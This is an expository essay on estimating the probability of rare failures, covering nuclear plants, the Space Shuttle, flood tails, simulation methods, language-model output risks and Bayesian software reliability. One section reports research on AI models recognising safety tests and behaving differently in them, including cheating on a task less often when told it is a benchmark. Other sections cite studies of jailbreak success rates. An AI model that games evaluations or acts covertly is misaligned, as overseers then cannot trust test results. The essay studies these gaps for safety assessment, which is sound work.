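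A more basic problem affects even the American figures, because the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model that the precursors are supposed to test. In the example with two generators, the model's frequency for this route to an accident is 1/20 × 1/50,000, or once in a million years. Suppose the modeller doesn't know that both generators draw on one fuel tank and that contaminated fuel stops both of them in 1 of every 100 losses of grid power. The true conditional probability is then about 1 in 1,900, and the true frequency is 26 times the model's.

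Precursor analysis would not reveal this error. The plant loses grid power once in 20 years, as the model predicts. The analyst assigns each loss a 1 in 50,000 conditional probability of an accident, adds up the probabilities and gets the same estimate as the model, one accident in a million years. The two estimates agree because both contain the same error. The comparison tests only how often the grid fails. If it failed every five years, the precursor estimate would be four times the model's, which would be evidence that the model underestimates grid failures.

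The selection of events has the same weakness, since a model that underestimates an event's risk may put it below the threshold. NRC reviewers can reduce this problem by keeping any report of an event that they think could have led to core damage. Analysts also have to judge some hazards separately because the models omit them. The NRC's plant models did not all include earthquakes until the end of 2017, and most still lacked internal fires or floods in 2024.

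Precursors are more useful for finding missing parts of a model. Contaminated fuel would stop both generators during a loss of grid power about once in 2,000 reactor-years. In a fleet of 100 similar plants, that would happen about once in 20 years, and 19 times out of 20 the operators would restore power in time. Engineers would then discover a connection that was missing from the model. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30 per cent of the non-negligible precursors between 2000 and 2010. This is direct evidence that the models were incomplete, and it does not depend on estimates of conditional probabilities. The NRC reasonably lists only "partial validation" of risk assessment practice among the programme's aims.

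### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle gives a cleaner test because each launch was one trial and nobody could dispute whether NASA had lost a crew. Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the Shuttle program's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

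Before Challenger was lost, the shuttle's flight record gave little reason to prefer either estimate. The probability of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight and almost 100 per cent under management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The safe flights were therefore about 1.3 times as probable under management's figure. After the loss on the 25th flight, the whole sequence was about 790 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under management's.

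NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million, so that estimate is untenable under any plausible way of counting. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits the record well, since it gives a probability of 39 per cent.

But this does not show that the engineers were right. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any constant risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The risk also changed over the programme. Near its end, NASA's safety analysts reassessed the early flights using what they had since learned about the vehicle's faults. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 10 on those flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. If that is correct, even the engineers' figure was about ten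 times too low for the early flights. With a 1 in 10 risk on each flight, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been only about 8 per cent.

The later assessment is also a model, and two losses are too few to confirm it. But it shows why the average loss rate over the whole programme, 1 in 68, may not match the risk to either the first crews or the last. The objection that nuclear plants change over time also applies to the Shuttle, although here the change makes the early estimates look worse.

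### Why refuting is easier than confirming

For the Shuttle, an accident was much stronger evidence than a clean record because a low risk estimate makes an accident very improbable but makes a clean record only slightly more probable than a higher estimate does. The same holds for reactors, for example when comparing accident frequencies of 1 in a million and 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Over 20,000 reactor-years, exactly one accident is about 19 times more probable under the higher frequency, while a record with no accidents is only 2.7 times more probable under the lower one.

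An accident count that matches the prediction is also weak support for the model. If the model predicts one accident and one occurs, the 90 per cent interval for the true frequency runs from about 1 in 390,000 to 1 in 4,200. A few events can refute an estimate that is far too low, if the validator defined an accident and chose the set of reactors in advance, but they cannot confirm a low estimate because many other estimates fit them equally well.

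For the newest reactors, this imbalance will last as long as the plants do. Ten EPRs running for 60 years each would accumulate 600 reactor-years. At Areva's figure, the chance of a core damage accident in that time is about 1 in 2,400, so a single accident would be strong evidence that the figure was wrong. Sixty years without an accident would be only 1.06 times as likely at Areva's figure as at a frequency about 140 times higher, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

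## Extrapolating from common events to rare ones

When a record contains too few accidents, analysts often turn to more common events. Precursor analysis uses events that stopped partway to an accident. Other methods extend a statistical curve from moderate events to extreme ones, or make a simulator produce failures far more often than the real system does. Each method assumes a relationship between the common events and the rare one that the common events alone can't fully test.

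### Fitting a curve to the tail

Suppose a town's levee is 7 metres high, and the river has never reached that level in 50 years of measurements. An engineer can still estimate how often it will, by choosing a lower threshold, such as 3 metres, and studying how far past floods rose above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, shows that for most familiar distributions the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows one formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

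P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is in metres and sets how quickly floods become rarer with height. The shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ makes extreme floods more common than this exponential would, while a negative ξ implies a maximum height. If ξ is −0.1, no flood can rise more than 10σ above the threshold.

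Small differences in shape hardly matter near the threshold and matter enormously far above it:

| Scale units above the threshold | Share of floods exceeding it, shape 0 | Share exceeding it, shape 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 in 100,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 91 |

If the scale is 0.4 metres, the top of the levee is ten scale units above the threshold. If two floods a year exceed 3 metres, the river would overtop the levee about once in 11,000 years with a shape of 0, and about once in 120 years with a shape of 0.2. The town would probably accept the first risk but rebuild the levee if it faced the second.

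Fifty years of records contain about 100 floods above the threshold. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where ξ is the true shape and n is the number of floods. If ξ is 0.2, the standard error is 0.12 and a typical 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, which includes both 0 and 0.2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the shape is not 0, the engineer would need about 220 floods, or 110 years of records, and the land upstream would change in that time. Lowering the threshold adds floods, but the formula fitted to them is only reliable above a high threshold, and the theory doesn't determine whether 3 metres is high enough.

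The method also assumes that floods larger than any on record come from the same process as the recorded ones. If every measured flood followed heavy rain, the fitted curve contains no information about floods from a burst dam.

### Making failures more common in a simulator

Engineers with a simulator can run it as often as computing time allows, but direct simulation is slow for rare events. Estimating a probability p with a standard error of 10 per cent of p takes about 100/p runs, which is 100 million for a probability of one in a million.

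Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating an altered system in which failures are common, then correcting for the alteration. Write p(x) for the probability of an outcome x in the real system, q(x) for its probability in the altered one, and h(x) for 1 if the outcome is a failure and 0 if not. With k runs of the altered system, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

In the protection system with two independent channels, each channel fails on 1 demand in 100. The engineer raises this probability to 1 in 2 for the simulation. Both channels now fail in a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs counts as (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004, of a failure. The average is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, which is the correct probability that both channels fail. About 300 runs give 10 per cent precision, whereas direct simulation needs about a million.

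The altered system has to make every important kind of failure more common. Suppose the simulator also includes the shared cause that disables both channels on 1 demand in 1,000, but the engineer forgets to raise its probability. The shared cause will be absent from all 300 runs about 74 per cent of the time. When it is absent, the estimate will be close to 1 in 12,000, although the true figure is 1 in 925, and the runs will vary so little that the estimate looks precise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". When such a failure does appear, its weight can be so large that the estimate is far too high.

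Subset simulation breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose a simulator generates pressure surges, and one in a million bursts the vessel. The engineer runs 20,000 random surges and notes the pressure that only the worst tenth exceed. Starting from those 2,000 surges, the engineer makes small random changes, rejecting any that bring the pressure back below that level, until there are 20,000 severe surges. The engineer then finds the pressure that a tenth of these exceed, and repeats the process. After six steps,

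0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million.

This takes about 120,000 runs instead of 100 million. If the runs in each step were independent, the standard error would be √(6 × 9/20,000), or about 5 per cent. In practice it is larger, because each new surge is a variation on an earlier one.

The method assumes that the system approaches failure through the intermediate levels. If a software fault during ordinary surges caused half of all bursts, the first 20,000 runs would almost certainly not include such a burst, and small changes to the severe surges would not produce one either. The estimate would then be about half the true figure.

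Both methods estimate how often the simulated system fails, which may differ from how often the real one does. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to testing driverless cars and robots in simulation. They warn that engineers may underestimate the risk if the simulated machine or its surroundings differ from the real ones.

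### Outputs too rare to sample

A language model can serve as its own simulator because researchers can run the actual software. They still need rare-event methods, because a one-in-a-million output appears about 1,000 times a day at a billion requests a day.

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three very small models and eight kinds of random text. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model would output next with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

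Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that would make the network produce the token. A third used the network's activations, the internal numbers it uses to calculate its output. It split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined the first part from every run with the second part from every other. This turned 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones without having to find an input that produced the token. The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, like the channels under an AND gate, and uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

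Importance sampling gave the best results, and the activation method also beat direct sampling. But many estimates were exactly zero, and the study's measure of error is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which an analyst facing a real rare event wouldn't have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The activation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their method, which applies a form of subset simulation to the activations, gave estimates that were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. Parulekar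 and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit between the activations and the distribution they had assumed.

Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton's measure is

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate.

On this measure, where lower scores are better, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The activation method beat Parulekar and Liu's on it because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's method did better or roughly tied on measures that treat the two errors about equally. A safety analyst has good reason to prefer overestimates, but a method that overestimates on these small models may not do so on others. Even the true probabilities are uncertain here, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

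Single tokens are also very different from the outputs that worry developers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers, estimating the probability that a randomly sampled answer would be harmful for each of 313 requests that a model ought to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

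They then sampled from an altered copy of each model that gave harmful answers more often, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model. With 1,000 samples per request, the results generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had produced no harmful answer, so it does not test the smallest estimates. One of those was about 1 in 7 million, while a rewording of the same request had an estimated probability of about 1 in 700, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

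### Subset simulation with a learned score

Subset simulation needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For a vessel, this measure can be pressure, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive one from data. They collect examples of normal and failed cases, use a neural network to convert each into a list of numbers, and score new cases by how close their numbers are to those of the failed cases.

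They first tested this on a program that reads handwritten digits. They estimated how often small random changes to an image would make the program misread the digit. The true rate, measured with a million changes per image, averaged 4.03 in 1,000. Five versions of the method gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 9.6. This accuracy is impressive, but the event isn't rare, since direct sampling would reach 10 per cent precision at that rate with about 25,000 runs.

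The language-model test involved attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The researchers also measured a common event here, since 5 to 25 per cent of the attempts succeeded. To get a rare-event rate, they multiplied the success rate by the small fraction of users they assumed would make such attempts, such as 1 in 1,000. The best score gave estimates within 2.6 per cent of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28 per cent. The estimates also depended on a correction for cases that the score misclassified, which required labelled examples of the failure. When the researchers kept the old correction for a different style of attempt, the error was about 42 per cent. Refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.9 per cent but required new labelled failures, which an analyst doesn't have for a failure that hasn't been seen yet.

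Wang and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption about how the method samples at each step, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, with 95 per cent confidence. This protects against false alarms but not against underestimates, which are the errors a developer needs to guard against when trying to show that a model is safe.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

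Extreme value theory can extend such estimates to queries that nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny p, but a larger deployment will include some with a higher one. The researchers convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that for high scores

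ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line. As a result, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by a third again gives 6.1, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is about 1 in 460. For 100,000 queries, it is 1 in 60.

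The straight line assumes a shape parameter of 0 on the scale of these scores. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons for expecting this, but they did not test other shapes for each forecast, and suggest doing so in future. Fixing the shape makes the forecast vary less than estimating the shape from ten points would, but it leaves out the uncertainty that led to estimates of both 120 and 11,000 years for the levee.

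The main experiment used 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. The new method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, compared with 2.4, or about 250-fold, for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were more accurate, with an average error of about six- or sevenfold.

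A forecast with a fifty-fold error is too inaccurate to give an exact probability, but a developer could still use it to learn that a behaviour absent from 1,000 queries is likely to appear among 90,000. The forecasts covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. Extending the same line to billions of queries would go well beyond what the researchers checked.

Their test and "deployment" queries also came from the same pool, as did those of Angell and colleagues. Angell and colleagues wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, used 30 per cent of the rewordings to forecast the worst risk among the rest, and found the forecasts reliable. With a random split, nearly every request has rewordings in both sets, which makes the test easier than predicting what future users will ask.

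### Checking the forecasts after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the figures from real use, though they had changed the procedure once after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

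Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test was right 54 per cent of the time.

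The high correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates would also get a high correlation. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their method would beat that forecaster, but the data for GPT-5.4 did not support it (p = 0.66). The method did better than the forecaster on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, where a forecast is most useful.

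The largest error was an underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment, so that any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulated and real environments explained most of the largest errors. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since replaced the part of the simulation that it suspects was responsible.

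This is the best evidence so far that developers can forecast fairly common failures, and it required no extrapolation to rarer ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10 per cent). They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it, which is importance sampling again. That would help only if earlier conversations contain the situations that cause the failure, and a new model with new tools may fail in situations that never arose with its predecessor.

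### When a model recognises a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks it classifies as real and on 1 in 100,000 it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, its failure rate will be about 1 in 50,000 in testing and 1 in 1,050 in use. A tail fitted to the test results would describe only the model's behaviour in tests.

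Those recognition rates are realistic. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether its own transcripts came from tests or real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests. It also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, were often enough to identify a test. Conversations from the simulated deployment looked much more like real ones, and the model classified them as tests at most 2.6 times as often as it did real conversations.

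Other models can do this too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Their c-statistics for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three main American developers did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost no such ability until recently but have nearly caught up with American ones.

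A model's written reasoning only partly reveals whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

Recognising a test undermines a forecast only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment from November, found a larger effect in a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task on which it could cheat, the model cheated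 in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so peralice calls the result tentative.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The models that did much worse in tests also guessed the purpose wrongly most often,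 which suggests that some of them failed because they were trying to do well on something the test wasn't measuring.

An analyst therefore can't correct for a model's recognition of tests by multiplying every result by a safety factor, because even the direction of the error varies. Knowing how often the model recognises tests isn't enough either. In an internal audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. The objection is fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

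Training can also make test results a less reliable guide to how a model behaves in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work in which OpenAI trained models not to act covertly. Covert behaviour in tests fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The paper proposes limiting safety claims to the test conditions wherever there is evidence that a model behaves differently in use.

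OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. A developer can use that gap to correct forecasts for failures that are common enough to count in both settings. For a failure that has never occurred in either, the developer would have to use the correction from more common failures, and would need some other reason to think it applies.

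## Combining structural arguments with test results

An engineer who has run a protection system through 1,000 realistic demands without a failure can claim, from those tests alone, an expected failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. The engineer may also know that the program is short, that a colleague has proved mathematically that it meets its specification, and that a reviewer has traced every cable without finding a shared part. The zero-failure rule cannot use this evidence because it contains no failure counts, but a Bayesian analysis can if an assessor turns it into a probability that the system has no faults.

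### A bound for the worst case

Let θ now stand for the probability that the system will never fail on a demand. Specialists call this the probability of perfection, although such a system may still have other faults, such as spelling mistakes on its display.

If the system is perfect, its probability of failure on demand, p, is zero. Otherwise p could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every range of values, which few assessors can supply. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, whereas a software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, in its simplest form, asks the assessor only for θ, the probability that the system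 is perfect. The analyst then uses whichever distribution of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, gives the worst answer.

That answer has a simple upper limit. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' theorem reduces the weight of each value of p in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that value would have passed. The expected probability of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − θ) × average of p(1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ) × average of (1 − p)ⁿ],

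where the averages run over the possible values of p for a faulty system. The denominator is at least θ. The product p(1 − p)ⁿ is small if p is tiny, because the system would hardly ever fail, and small if p is large, because the system would have failed during the tests. It peaks at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is slightly less than 1/(en), with e = 2.718. Whatever the distribution, therefore,

expected probability of failure ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ e n).

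With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the limit is 0.1 / (0.9 × 2.718 × 1,000), or about 4 in 100,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact worst case as 3.9 in 100,000. This occurs if a faulty system would fail about once in 1,000 demands, just rarely enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests.

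If an assessor skips the search for the worst case and treats every value of p above zero as equally plausible, the expected failure probability after the clean run is about 1 in 9 million, more than 350 times lower than the worst case. The whole difference comes from an assumption that the assessor made for convenience. The assumption looks pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system fails on half its demands on average, but nearly all such systems would have failed early in the tests, so the clean run rules them out.

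### How much comes from the tests

The table shows the limit for several values of θ. The first row gives the limit without θ, assuming every value of p is equally plausible before the tests.

| Probability of perfection | After 100 clean demands | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None claimed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
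| 0.99 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |

An assessor who gives a system a 0.9 probability of having no faults (θ = 0.9) can claim a failure probability about 24 times lower than the same tests support alone. Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the claim as much as running eleven times as many tests. The tests are still essential, because θ doesn't measure how often a faulty system would fail. Before any tests, a faulty system might fail every time, so with a θ of 0.9 the expected failure probability could be as high as 1 in 10.

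The gain from including θ, the prior probability that the system is perfect, is largest for long periods of use. Without θ, a system that has survived n demands has only an even chance of surviving another n. Under Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case method, that chance is at least 83 per cent if θ is 0.5, and at least 97 per cent if θ is 0.9. The chance of no failure over any period is at least θ, because a perfect system never fails.

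Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. With hours in place of demands, a θ of 0.9 reduces the failure-free operation needed for an expected rate that low from a billion hours to 41 million, or about 4,700 years. A θ of 0.999 reduces it to 42 years, which 42 copies of the system could complete in one year. Testing to this target is therefore practical only for an assessor who was already almost sure that the software had no dangerous faults.

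Assessors who doubt that any real system is perfect can state a weaker belief, but they gain less. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 per cent sure that p is below 1 in 2,000 and will say nothing more. Before testing, the expert can claim only about 1 in 95, because the other 1 per cent might be a system that always fails. After 50 clean demands, the claim improves to about 1 in 1,750, but even a million clean demands can't improve it beyond 1 in 2,000. This limit, which a belief in perfection would remove, exists because the worst case places all the expert's confidence exactly at that figure.

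### What could justify θ

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of argument for θ. In one, an organisation points to similar products it built in the same way that turned out to have no faults. Each product then counts as one trial, so the zero-failure rule applies to products as it does to demands. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 in 10 products has a fault, the organisation needs 29 faultless ones, and for 1 in 100 it needs about 300. Few makers of nuclear protection systems have built 29, and even a product that has run for decades may contain a fault that nobody has found.

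Alternatively, the organisation could estimate how many faults its checks miss. Suppose programs of this kind contain two faults on average before verification, and verification finds 95 per cent of them. The average left is 0.1, and if faults occur independently, the chance θ that none is left is e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent. If verification finds only 80 per cent, θ falls to 67 per cent and the limit after 1,000 demands more than quadruples. The detection rate is hard to estimate because the records omit faults that everyone missed. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether compliance with software standards justifies confidence that a program has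 no faults.

Without such figures, θ is mostly expert judgement. Even so, evidence of good practice is better used to estimate θ than in the usual way. Safety standards often link a set of development practices directly to a failure rate, such as 1 in 10,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini object that proofs and inspections aim to remove all faults, so they are evidence about whether any remain, not about how often a remaining fault would cause a failure.

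Testing cannot easily justify a high θ either. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, report that in the worst case no number of passed tests raises confidence in perfection, because a tiny failure probability would explain the clean record just as well. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99 per cent chance of never failing if p is 1 in 10,000, so that value would be low enough for one plant.

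Testing would raise confidence quickly if every possible fault caused at least 1 failure in 100 demands. A run of 1,000 demands without failure would then reduce the probability of a fault from 50% to about 1 in 23,000. Engineers can rarely establish such a minimum failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, add that making faults easier to trigger means that any that survive testing will cause more failures in use. For a program too complex to be perfect, this change may leave users worse off.

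A single failure reduces θ to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic, since operators normally withdraw a supposedly faultless system when they see it fail. The repaired program needs a new θ, and the failure is a reason to set it lower. Even an engineer who relies on tests alone should take the failure into account. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider a system that must pass 4,602 demands to support a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per demand with 99 per cent confidence. If it fails on the 1,000th, they would require it to pass another 5,635 after the repair. Restarting the original test seems cautious but is therefore too lenient.

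### Worst for one purpose only

The method protects an assessor only against a bad choice of distribution for p. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution for the worst case and stress that it depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model. A distribution that overstates the risk of failure on the next demand may understate the risk over the next thousand.

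The statistical model here assumes independent demands, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence had large effects. Suppose, as an extreme example, that the assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the test rig in effect repeated one demand 1,000 times. If it did, a system that fails on half of all demands would have had an even chance of passing. This doubt raises the worst-case failure probability from 4 in 100,000 to about 1.4 in 1,000, and a longer run on the same rig would not lower it.

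Coarse records cause similar trouble. A driverless car may have a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and it can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record failures but not which kind occurred. They find that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also describe recent extensions of the method that suit cars better than reactors. One lets assessors reuse evidence from before a software update, assuming the update improved the software or at least did no harm. Another is for fleets released in stages, with each stage short compared with the safe operation before it.

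### A complex channel and a simple one

A high θ is most plausible for a very simple system, but operators usually want features that a simple system lacks. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has both a complex protection system and a simple one, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody tried to claim that it was perfect. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the primary system met its original requirement of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim.

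Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to combine the two claims. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The pair fails on a demand only if A fails and B has a fault. Assume, pessimistically, that a faulty B fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault).

We can multiply A's probability of failure by the probability that B has a fault, because a difficult demand that makes A more likely to fail cannot affect whether B already has a fault. Multiplying failure probabilities was wrong for the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because difficult inputs made several of them fail together.

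If A fails on 1 demand in 100 and the assessor gives B a 1 in 100 chance of having a fault, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The original fault tree gave the same figure for two ordinary channels, but that required the assumption that they failed independently. The new figure instead combines a 99 per cent chance that the pair never fails with a 1 per cent chance that it fails as often as A. If fifty plants install the same design of B, either all of them will have the fault or none will.

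The assessor's doubts about A and B may also be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the reactor, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one term, C, and assume that the system always fails if one is present:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B has a fault).

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, which gives about 2 in 100,000. Reducing the chance of a fault in B a hundredfold would only bring this down to about 1 in 100,000, because C would remain. They admit that nobody has experience assessing the chance that a program is imperfect. They take their value for C from British practice, where assessors commonly refuse to accept that any system has a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

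In later work that they cite, the assessor avoids C by using the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95 per cent sure that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that the chance of a fault in B is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85 per cent sure that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. This holds no matter how closely the two doubts are linked, but it leaves a 15 per cent chance that the claim is wrong by an unknown amount.

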